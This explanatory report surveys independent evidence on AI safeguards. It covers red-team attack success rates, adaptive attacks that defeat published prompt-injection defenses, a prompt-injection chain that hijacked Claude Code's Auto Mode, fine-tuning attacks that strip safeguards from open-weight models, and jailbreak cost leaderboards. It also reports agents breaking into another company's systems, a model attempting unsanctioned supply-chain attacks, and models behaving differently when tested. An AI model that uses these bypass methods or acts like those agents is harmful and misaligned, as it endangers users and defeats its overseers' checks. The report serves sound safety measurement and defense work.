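# How Well AI Safeguards Work: The Independent Evidence and Its Gaps

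## What AI safeguards are and why their strength is hard to measure

An AI safeguard is a technical measure meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to culture a pathogen is one example. Developers need safeguards because the abilities that make a model useful often make it dangerous too. A model that writes good code, for instance, can also help someone break into computers. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a short supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger protections to new models in 2025. They did so as a precaution, because they could not rule out from their own tests that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. The case for releasing such models depends largely on these protections working.

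### Where safeguards act

The earliest safeguard a developer can apply is filtering the training data. A model that has learned from virology papers may give better help with a dangerous virus, so a developer can remove such papers before training starts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey published in February 2026, filtering seems to work better against a broad field of knowledge than against a narrow behavior. Filtering datasets as large as those used for training is expensive and error-prone, and whether a document is harmful often depends on the context.

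Refusal training teaches a model to withhold harmful knowledge but doesn't remove it. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rated well. In adversarial training, developers also write attacks and train the model to refuse them. Users get around this training with jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. Well-known jailbreaks put the request into Morse code or a language that is rare in the training data, or begin with invented exchanges in which the model complies. Many current models resist most of these. But developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers tend to find new jailbreaks before developers can defend against them.

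Content filters, often called classifiers, are separate programs that screen what goes into a model or comes out of it. Other monitors check the reasoning that some models write before answering, or look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. Filters use extra computing power, and some attacks get past them too.

Besides monitoring conversations, developers can look for patterns of misuse across an account, close accounts they connect with crime, and verify people's identities before giving them access to riskier abilities. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by an AI governance research organization, treats access control and monitoring as separate practices.

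Filters and account checks only work while the developer runs the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and a user who runs their own copy can leave the filters out. The only safeguards left are those built into the model itself, which the user can try to remove by fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. Tamper resistance is the ability of safeguards to withstand this. Developers can try to achieve it through "unlearning", which is training that tries to suppress dangerous knowledge, or by filtering that knowledge out of the training data. A developer who finds a flaw after release cannot recall the downloaded copies or make anyone install a fix.

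### Layers that fail together

Each of these measures has weaknesses, so developers combine them in layers, a strategy they call defense in depth. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) borrows the idea from nuclear reactor safety and cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes in every slice line up.

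Suppose three layers of safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, about one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques whose failures are perfectly correlated, so that combining them adds no protection. It concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more often, but in different situations from the others, to a stronger one that fails when they do.

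*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* gives an example of this from outside AI, in which a single accident disabled three of a bomb's four safety mechanisms. The bomb's fall from an aircraft disengaged one of them, and the breakup of the aircraft made two more useless.

AI safeguards can share weaknesses in the same way. Someone who wants to steal an old car can ask in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch, and in another which wires have to touch inside it. Each question looks innocent on its own, so it can get past the model's refusal training, the input filter and the output filter. A monitor that reads both conversations together might detect the plan. Developers also often build filters and monitors out of language models, so these safeguards may share weaknesses because of their common origin. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software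 that AI models write, defend and test, cites evidence that the errors of different models grow more correlated as the models become more capable. It is unclear how far this applies to a chatbot and its filter.

Attackers can also deliberately combine the weaknesses of different layers. Bengio and colleagues point to research in which sophisticated attacks, designed to break each layer in turn, defeated several at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes defense in depth as layers of independent safeguards, and its benefit depends on that independence. To check it, a tester would have to record how often two layers miss the same attack, because separate scores for each layer don't show this.

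### What an attack success rate measures

The usual measure of a safeguard's strength is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. Testers obtain it by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. The rate depends as much on the test as on the model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that invalid comparisons are common in red-teaming. They liken these to comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one to decide which treatment is better.

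The measured rate for the same model depends first on which harmful requests the tester picks and how the tester disguises them. It also depends on whether the tester fixed the attacks in advance or adjusted them to the defense. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the red team's makeup and instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the outcome significantly.

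A judge then has to decide which answers count as successes. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another AI model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the standard it approximates, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks a policy. A phrase search can count an answer as a success because it opens agreeably, even if the rest is useless. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that AI judges favor models that resemble them.

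The number of tries can matter more than either. If every try succeeds with the same probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all *k* tries fail. With *p* at 6.7% and ten tries, it is 0.933^10, or about 0.50, so the attacker gets through about half the time. Two developers could therefore report 6.7% and 50% for the same safeguard, one measuring a single try and the other ten.

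Real tries are not independent, though. Some requests get through almost every time and others almost never, and repeating a request that never works gains nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts many times each and estimated each prompt's success probability. As they raised the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, the average success rate on a single try stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, but the spread of probabilities across the prompts changed a great deal.

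The spread decides what ten tries are worth. In the three invented cases below, a single try succeeds 6.7% of the time on average.

| How success is spread over the requests | Success on one try | Success within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request works 6.7% of the time | 6.7% | about 50% |
| A fifth of requests work 33.5% of the time, the rest never | 6.7% | about 20% |
| 6.7% of requests always work, the rest never | 6.7% | 6.7% |

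For an attacker who only repeats a request, the formula gives an upper limit on the chance of success. An attacker can exceed that limit by learning from each refusal and rewriting the next attempt, but will fall short of it if the developer closes the account after the third attempt. A single percentage doesn't show these differences, and a reader can't calculate a one-try figure from a ten-try figure without knowing the spread.

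A safeguard with a low attack success rate can also block many harmless requests, which the rate doesn't measure. A filter that blocks every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones, it will block about a hundred harmless requests for each malicious one it receives. Both the *Second Key Update* and the 2026 report warn of a trade-off between safety and usefulness. An attack success rate therefore means little without the share of harmless requests that the same safeguard refuses at the same settings.

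Even a carefully measured rate describes a model's answers in a test, which are only indirect evidence of harm in the world. The rate can overstate the risk, because a model may comply with a request but give wrong instructions, or correct ones that the user could have found elsewhere. Someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials and skill, and controls on laboratory reagents may stop a person even when the chatbot's safeguards do not. The rate can also understate the risk, because a capable attacker may need only one success, and a model that refuses in a test may still help with the same project when it is split into harmless-looking pieces. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreaking studies treat refusal as equivalent to safety, which researchers increasingly question. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers and outside researchers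 are in the early stages of looking for structured ways to estimate the remaining risk from test results, taking into account the combined effect of the controls.

### The second Key Update and the 2026 report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest the field has to a shared reading of this evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and over 30 countries and international organizations back it, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The organizers added short Key Updates because the field was changing too fast for one report a year. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the second, published on November 25, 2025. A panel with members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD gave technical feedback.

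Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed about half the time when they get ten tries. The figure comes from success rates that AI developers reported for major models released between spring 2024 and summer 2025, and those rates had been falling slowly. Bengio and colleagues trace the data, through an Anthropic document, to a study that crowdsourced more than 60,000 successful attacks. They mark both sources as coming from AI companies or from teams in which at least half the members work for such companies. Outsiders did not control how the figures reached the public, but that is no reason to dismiss them, and developers have little motive to exaggerate how often their own models fail.

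The figure also covers only prompt injection, which usually means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user's intent. Bengio and colleagues define the term more loosely, as inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, and in their list of highlights they describe the result as if it applied to bypassing safeguards in general. The chance of getting weapons instructions out of a chatbot in ten tries could be much lower or higher, because that is a different attack, often against different filters.

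Bengio and colleagues write that techniques for reducing the risks of open-weight models "remain immature", citing research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. They regard filtering the training data as more promising. According to the 2026 report, filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

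The Update concludes that the overall effectiveness of current measures "remains uncertain", and links this to a shortage of shared metrics and evaluation methods. Part of the problem is that developers build and release models so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them. Measurement is also difficult because developers keep changing how systems work and attackers keep changing what they try. Bengio and colleagues cite studies which found that evaluation reports left out details readers needed, and that leading firms often had no system for connecting real incidents to their safety documents. An OECD analysis of 20 organizations found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. This failure to check outcomes seems the most serious gap, because better laboratory metrics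 would not close it.

The full report of February 2026 is more positive about some individual tools. It rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them. But it still finds that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose. It also warns that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little access or time. It adds that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently, so a safeguard could look stronger in the laboratory than it is in use.

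No third Key Update seems to have followed. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a web page that the department revised in June 2026, still describes the November document as the second of two. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, a separate group of 40 experts, has since considered safeguards for AI agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps. In September 2026 it examined a July incident in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), the panel found that safeguards "are not advancing at the pace of capabilities". The panel left open whether today's safeguards will hold once agents can understand and plan around them.

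## Published defenses that failed when tested again

Researchers who propose a new defense usually test it themselves, and many report that almost no attack gets through. These results often come from static attacks, which the tester chooses in advance. Testers typically take a list of jailbreaks that worked on older models and count how many get past the new defense. Real attackers can adapt by finding out how a defense works, watching what it blocks and changing their approach until something gets through.

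### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses with adaptive attacks. Most of the defenses were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Three of the defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective passage found by automatic optimization. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are content filters.

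The remaining two defenses depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions.

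Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, and chose the ones they thought most likely to work against each defense. All four propose an attack, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them.

- The gradient attacker uses the model's internal calculations to work out which words to swap. It needs access to the model's insides, and Nasr and colleagues found it unreliable.
- The reinforcement learning attacker is a language model that receives a reward when an attack goes well. It makes five attempts per session, over 32 sessions for each sample, and its own parameters change as it learns.
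- The search attacker has one language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts while another grades them from 1 to 10. It can query the target up to 800 times.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles messages, travel bookings and other office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. Static attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses. Each cell in the table below gives the static rate, then the adaptive rate.

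| Model | No defense | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |

The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign 70B, which had already been trained to resist prompt injection and let through only 5% of the static attacks with no extra defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely changed even the static rate. Much of the protection behind the 1% therefore came from the model's training rather than the Spotlighting prompt.

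GPT-5 Mini is the exception in the table. Spotlighting seems to have helped it, although Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness. They believe a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they did not test this.

The other families of defenses did little better. Static attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time, while search succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement learning attacker beat Circuit Breakers every time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, search got past three of the four filters in at least 90% of cases and past the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked and 95% of the time with it, so keeping the defense secret gave some protection, but not much.

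These numbers can't be used to rank the defenses, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defense's original test procedure, so the tasks and the definition of success differ. The 12 defenses also leave out one promising design, in which an agent settles its plan before it reads anything untrusted. The team skipped it because the design itself would have blocked the attacks in most of the chosen scenarios. Such agents can do only some kinds of work, because many tasks require reading something before deciding what to do next.

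### What an expensive break says about ordinary misuse

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power to test whether the defenses could be broken at all. They left open how much computing power a successful attack needs. A 95% success rate under those conditions is therefore a poor estimate of how often a casual user would succeed.

The searches were often short, though. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, half of the successful searches needed 14 queries or fewer, compared with 13 without a defense. But a strong model at its maximum reasoning setting wrote each query, and when the target was a filter, the model could also see the filter's confidence score. A person guessing in a chat window would get much less from 14 attempts.

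The competition comes closer to ordinary attackers, since its participants ranged from experts to beginners. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with extended reasoning, 11.1% of their submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. The size of this apparent benefit is uncertain, because the success rate in the same competition rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was placed in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A filter is unlikely to help attackers that much, so differences in who took part and how hard they tried probably explain some of the change. The pooled result is clearer. At least one person broke each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacker tried, while search broke 69% of them.

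A rare success matters more if others can reuse it. An expert can plant one prompt injection on a page that thousands of agents will read. A jailbreak that took a week to find can appear on a forum the next day, and people with little skill can then use it until the developer blocks it. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defense alone, though, and a company that monitors accounts might have cut off an attacker long before the 800th query. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which seems right, but a developer can't rely on a filter to stop a determined group.

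Designers have started to run adaptive tests themselves, but these tests can miss stronger attacks. The designers of JBShield, a defense that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity, reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, including against an attack modified to evade it. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, built a different attack around its detection rule and averaged 46.2% on Llama 3 8B, with a best result of 53.4%. They then proposed a replacement and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attempt reached 7% and took 13 times as much computation. Like JBShield's original 0%, that figure comes from the defense's own designers and still needs independent testing.

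### Claude Code's Auto Mode

A similar gap appeared in a product in August 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an Auto Mode in which a classifier reviews its actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 prompt injection scenarios, which it had kept from Anthropic, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode.

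Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were static attacks when used on Opus 5. They were also too weak to test Auto Mode well. With the permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. Repeating a scenario ten times adds little variety. If each new scenario of this kind had a 4% chance of working, 72 in a row would still fail about one time in 20.

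Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, wanted to see whether the zero result would hold up against a targeted attack. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), which he published as wunderwuzzi, describes how a request to summarize a web page ended with Claude running an attacker's code. The site led Claude through a series of steps that each looked reasonable. Claude correctly refused to run a program that came with a download, but running the program it wrote instead set off malicious code hidden among the downloaded files.

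Rehberger tried three variants five times each. The blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that they worked three, three and four times, which gives his range of 60% to 80%. Ten successes in 15 runs could come from a true rate anywhere between roughly 40% and 85%, and the runs tested only one line of attack.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behavior was "working as designed", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. In his paraphrase, the company described Auto Mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no security guarantee. Its announcement had already said that Auto Mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Rehberger advises running such agents in an isolated environment, so that a hijacked one can do little damage.

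Auto Mode may still be safer than the manual approval it replaced. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and Auto Mode caught it 89% of the time. But that experiment measured inattention to an obvious danger, and Rehberger's attack contained no obviously dangerous step.

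### Safeguards inside downloadable models

Anthropic can change Auto Mode after a report like Rehberger's because Claude runs on servers the company controls. Developers of open-weight models give up that control on release and can no longer rely on filters or account bans. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public documents don't indicate that these developers were comprehensively testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

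Any remaining protection must survive changes to the model itself. Researchers often measure these changes in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the model slightly using a batch of examples. Ordinary refusal training fails after a few steps. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first released in August 2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues proposed TAR, a method that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and teaches the model to withstand them. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps and that the model kept its harmless abilities.

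The first retest followed within months. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presented several case studies of such defenses and cautioned against relying on them too heavily in their current state. According to a 2025 review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), papers on tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside red teams have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

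Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models under one protocol. Five of the models had special defenses. For most pairings of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result, because a defense can look strong against one way of fine-tuning and fail against another that differs only in its settings. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a compliant model that can no longer reason is of little use.

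For every model, at least one attack reached a score above 0.74. TAR did best among the defended versions of Llama 3 8B, lowering the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Tamirisa and colleagues had tested the model on MMLU, which is older and easier, and this may be why they saw less damage. The loss of ability also casts doubt on the apparent gain in safety, because a weaker model tends to give less specific and convincing answers to harmful questions too.

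Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a much weaker attack, which was limited to 64 steps and used data with 2% harmful examples. Booster, for example, cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07 after the team tuned its settings. Such a defense could be useful where a company controls the fine-tuning and can limit what customers do, but someone with their own copy of the model can train it for more than 64 steps.

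Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and were far smaller than the leading open-weight models of 2026. But in a preliminary test, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples took a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model from this kind of attack.

An attacker may not need fine-tuning. Tamper-resistant training is based on the assumption that the attacker has to teach the model something harmful, but a model trained on much of the internet often already contains that information. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried well-known jailbreaking methods on models with such defenses. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across three sets of harmful requests. The researchers propose a training method that resists abliteration, an attack that finds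 and removes the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. However, they also conclude that future tests should cover more than fine-tuning.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model but often leaves it recoverable, which would explain why fewer than 100 examples could reverse it in the research that the second Key Update cites. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters the training data, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject from scratch. That takes far more data and computing than restoring partly retained knowledge, which probably explains why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports a tenfold advantage for filtering over later defenses. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calls *Deep Ignorance* the biggest leap so far.

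Filtering has had less outside scrutiny than the defenses that failed. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards that make a model refuse, so their results don't show how a filtered model would fare against the same nine attacks. Filtering also can't stop a user from giving the model the missing papers to read. According to the essay, an attacker may also have another AI model to help with the engineering. Tamper resistance would then mostly add to the effort an attack takes, and that effort would fall as the helper models improved.

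## What outside testers found in deployed models

Most of those retests examined one defense at a time. Outsiders can also attack a deployed model with all its safeguards in place, through the interface that customers use. A government institute, a nonprofit and two companies published broad results of this kind between December 2025 and December 2026, each using a different measure of safeguard strength.

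### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, covering two years of its testing. Its staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across many harmful requests. They found one in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

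Some systems took far more work to break than others. On one model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. On another, released six months later, the team had to develop a new attack and spent more than seven hours, roughly 40 times the effort. Both attacks sought help with biological misuse, one of the areas developers defend most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies compared five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

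Expert time measures how long a skilled attacker needs to find the first method that works. It depends on what the expert already knows, and the first model was broken so quickly because somebody had already published the weakness. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, though not to reuse a finished one. Expert time also doesn't account for the chance that the attacker's account will be banned.

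The institute doesn't name the two models and says it aims to show trends, not to compare developers. Without names, a reader can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards in six months or two companies differed all along. The second explanation is plausible, because the institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent models, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Anonymity also prevents customers from avoiding the weak model and other researchers from repeating the test on it.

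The UK AI Security Institute probably owes some of its access to this discretion. According to Davies, his team works with most of the leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to find attacks and fix them. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. These ties leave the public with less detail than the companies have. They are not a reason to doubt a result of "we broke everything", since the companies are unlikely to have wanted that result.

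In 2026 the institute named a model it had tested, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including agent tasks with several steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI had supplied those requests, so it shaped part of the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version.

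For a later report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute switched off the model's cyber filters to see what it would attempt, so the report doesn't measure safeguards.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization in Berkeley, named the models it tested and reported the cost of breaking each one's safeguards. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 attack components from papers, code repositories and online forums, and added a few of their own. Twenty-three components carry the harmful request, for instance by presenting it as missing text in a technical book. The others add elements such as a persona, invented earlier exchanges, an encoding or a scripted follow-up question. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

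The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. They tested each combination in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To reach the final test in a domain, a combination had to succeed on at least half of eight harmful requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it then succeeded on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72 requests.

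| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert had half as many tries, so the success rates show a larger advantage than the raw counts do. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The two methods mostly succeeded in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weak points more efficiently.

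The tests of the four models in the table finished in mid-July 2026. Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 in June and restored it before the test, so the result applies to its safeguards after its return. Timm and colleagues had tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 about two weeks earlier and found no universal jailbreaks for those models either.

The $58 and $278 are simple averages. Timm and colleagues divided the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that they spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and has to make sure that it is reliable. The team therefore also modeled an attacker who takes one combination at a time and tries it on eight requests. The attacker drops it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise continues to 103 requests. The expected cost is then

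price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy

Suppose a tenth of the combinations pass the first eight requests. The attacker then makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination. If 20 in 1,000 combinations would pass both stages, the attacker expects to try about 50 to find one that works, which takes about 875 attempts. The redundancy factor raises this estimate when the successful combinations are near-copies of one another, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

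The price depends heavily on the method. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives an average of $24. The modeled attacker would pay $206, or $954 without the eight-request screen. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the prices. All of the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

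### What zero successes can show

When no combination works, the formula divides by zero and gives no price, so Timm and colleagues instead worked out the highest success rate that would still fit the result. If a share *p* of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of drawing 1,000 and finding none would be (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the data rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above roughly three in a thousand. They can't distinguish zero from a rate of one in a thousand, which would mean more than 100,000 working jailbreaks among the more than 100 million combinations.

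Timm and colleagues convert this limit into a cost of at least $14,200. They give the same figure for every model and domain in which they found nothing, so it doesn't show which of the two strong models is stronger. The figure may also be too high, because it is the same whether or not the attacker first screens combinations on eight requests. Screening cuts the typical estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from $3,300 to $393, so an attacker who drops most failures after eight requests should reach the limit for much less than $14,200. The bound also applies only to an attacker who draws at random from these components, and one with a better idea could spend almost nothing.

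The grading adds more uncertainty. Three automated graders judged whether each answer was compliant, relevant and detailed enough. Compared with human labels for 600 answers, they wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes, but they missed 23.6% of the real successes, and a third of those in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% in biology and fall short of the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread quite that evenly across jailbreaks, because the expert's combinations included 10 universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, they weaken the finding that Grok 4.5 had none. That finding also conflicts with the launch announcement, which describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every domain.

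Timm and colleagues argue that the graders' misses don't affect the comparison between models, but their evidence covers only the weakly defended ones. The human labelers found no real successes in the 200 answers they checked from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so nobody knows how often the graders would miss a successful attack on a well-defended model.

The largest limitation is that Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, because searching against a live model for so many combinations would have cost too much. Adaptive attackers had already beaten most of the 12 published defenses that stopped static attacks. Static attacks may also have missed weaknesses in GPT-5.5. FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed combinations produced no universal jailbreak in any domain, including cyber, where the institute's experts had developed one in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards after the institute's test.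 The update may have worked, or FAR.AI's attacks may have been too weak to find what the experts found.

FAR.AI uses the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails lacks protection that other developers already provide. Passing is much weaker evidence about a model's safeguards, and FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI systems. They would also need to test how many harmless requests a model refuses, because the leaderboard doesn't measure this and a developer could meet the standard by refusing most chemistry questions.

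FAR.AI designed, ran and published the test itself, though it also helps developers test their models. Before publication, it sent the companies an unredacted report so they could correct factual errors. The leaderboard covers only closed models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) separately tested the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. One public jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, still worked unchanged.

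### Break rates in public competitions

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, relies on the kind of human attackers that FAR.AI's July test left out. It pays prizes to people who break anonymous models in public competitions, and uses the attacks they find to build private benchmarks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the results. In early December 2026 its newest figures for attempts to get help with weapons were:

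| Model | Chemical: chance of a break per attempt | Biological: chance of a break per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A new model may resist the attacks in these benchmarks more easily than those of a live attacker, because the benchmark attacks come from earlier competitions, where people often developed them against earlier models.

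In the competitions themselves, people can adapt to the model they are attacking. The latest, Hazard Hunt, ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, with 24 models. Attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). Even at the lowest rate, a persistent attacker could still succeed, though how much repeated attempts help depends on how successes are spread across requests.

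A rate per attempt also averages over people with very different levels of skill. In competition totals covering 26 models, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, each counted as an attempt. About 2.8% of the messages led to a break, but only 1,179 people, roughly a quarter, achieved any, and they averaged more than 130 each. A skilled attacker's success rate is therefore probably well above the published figure, and a competition with more beginners would make the same models look safer.

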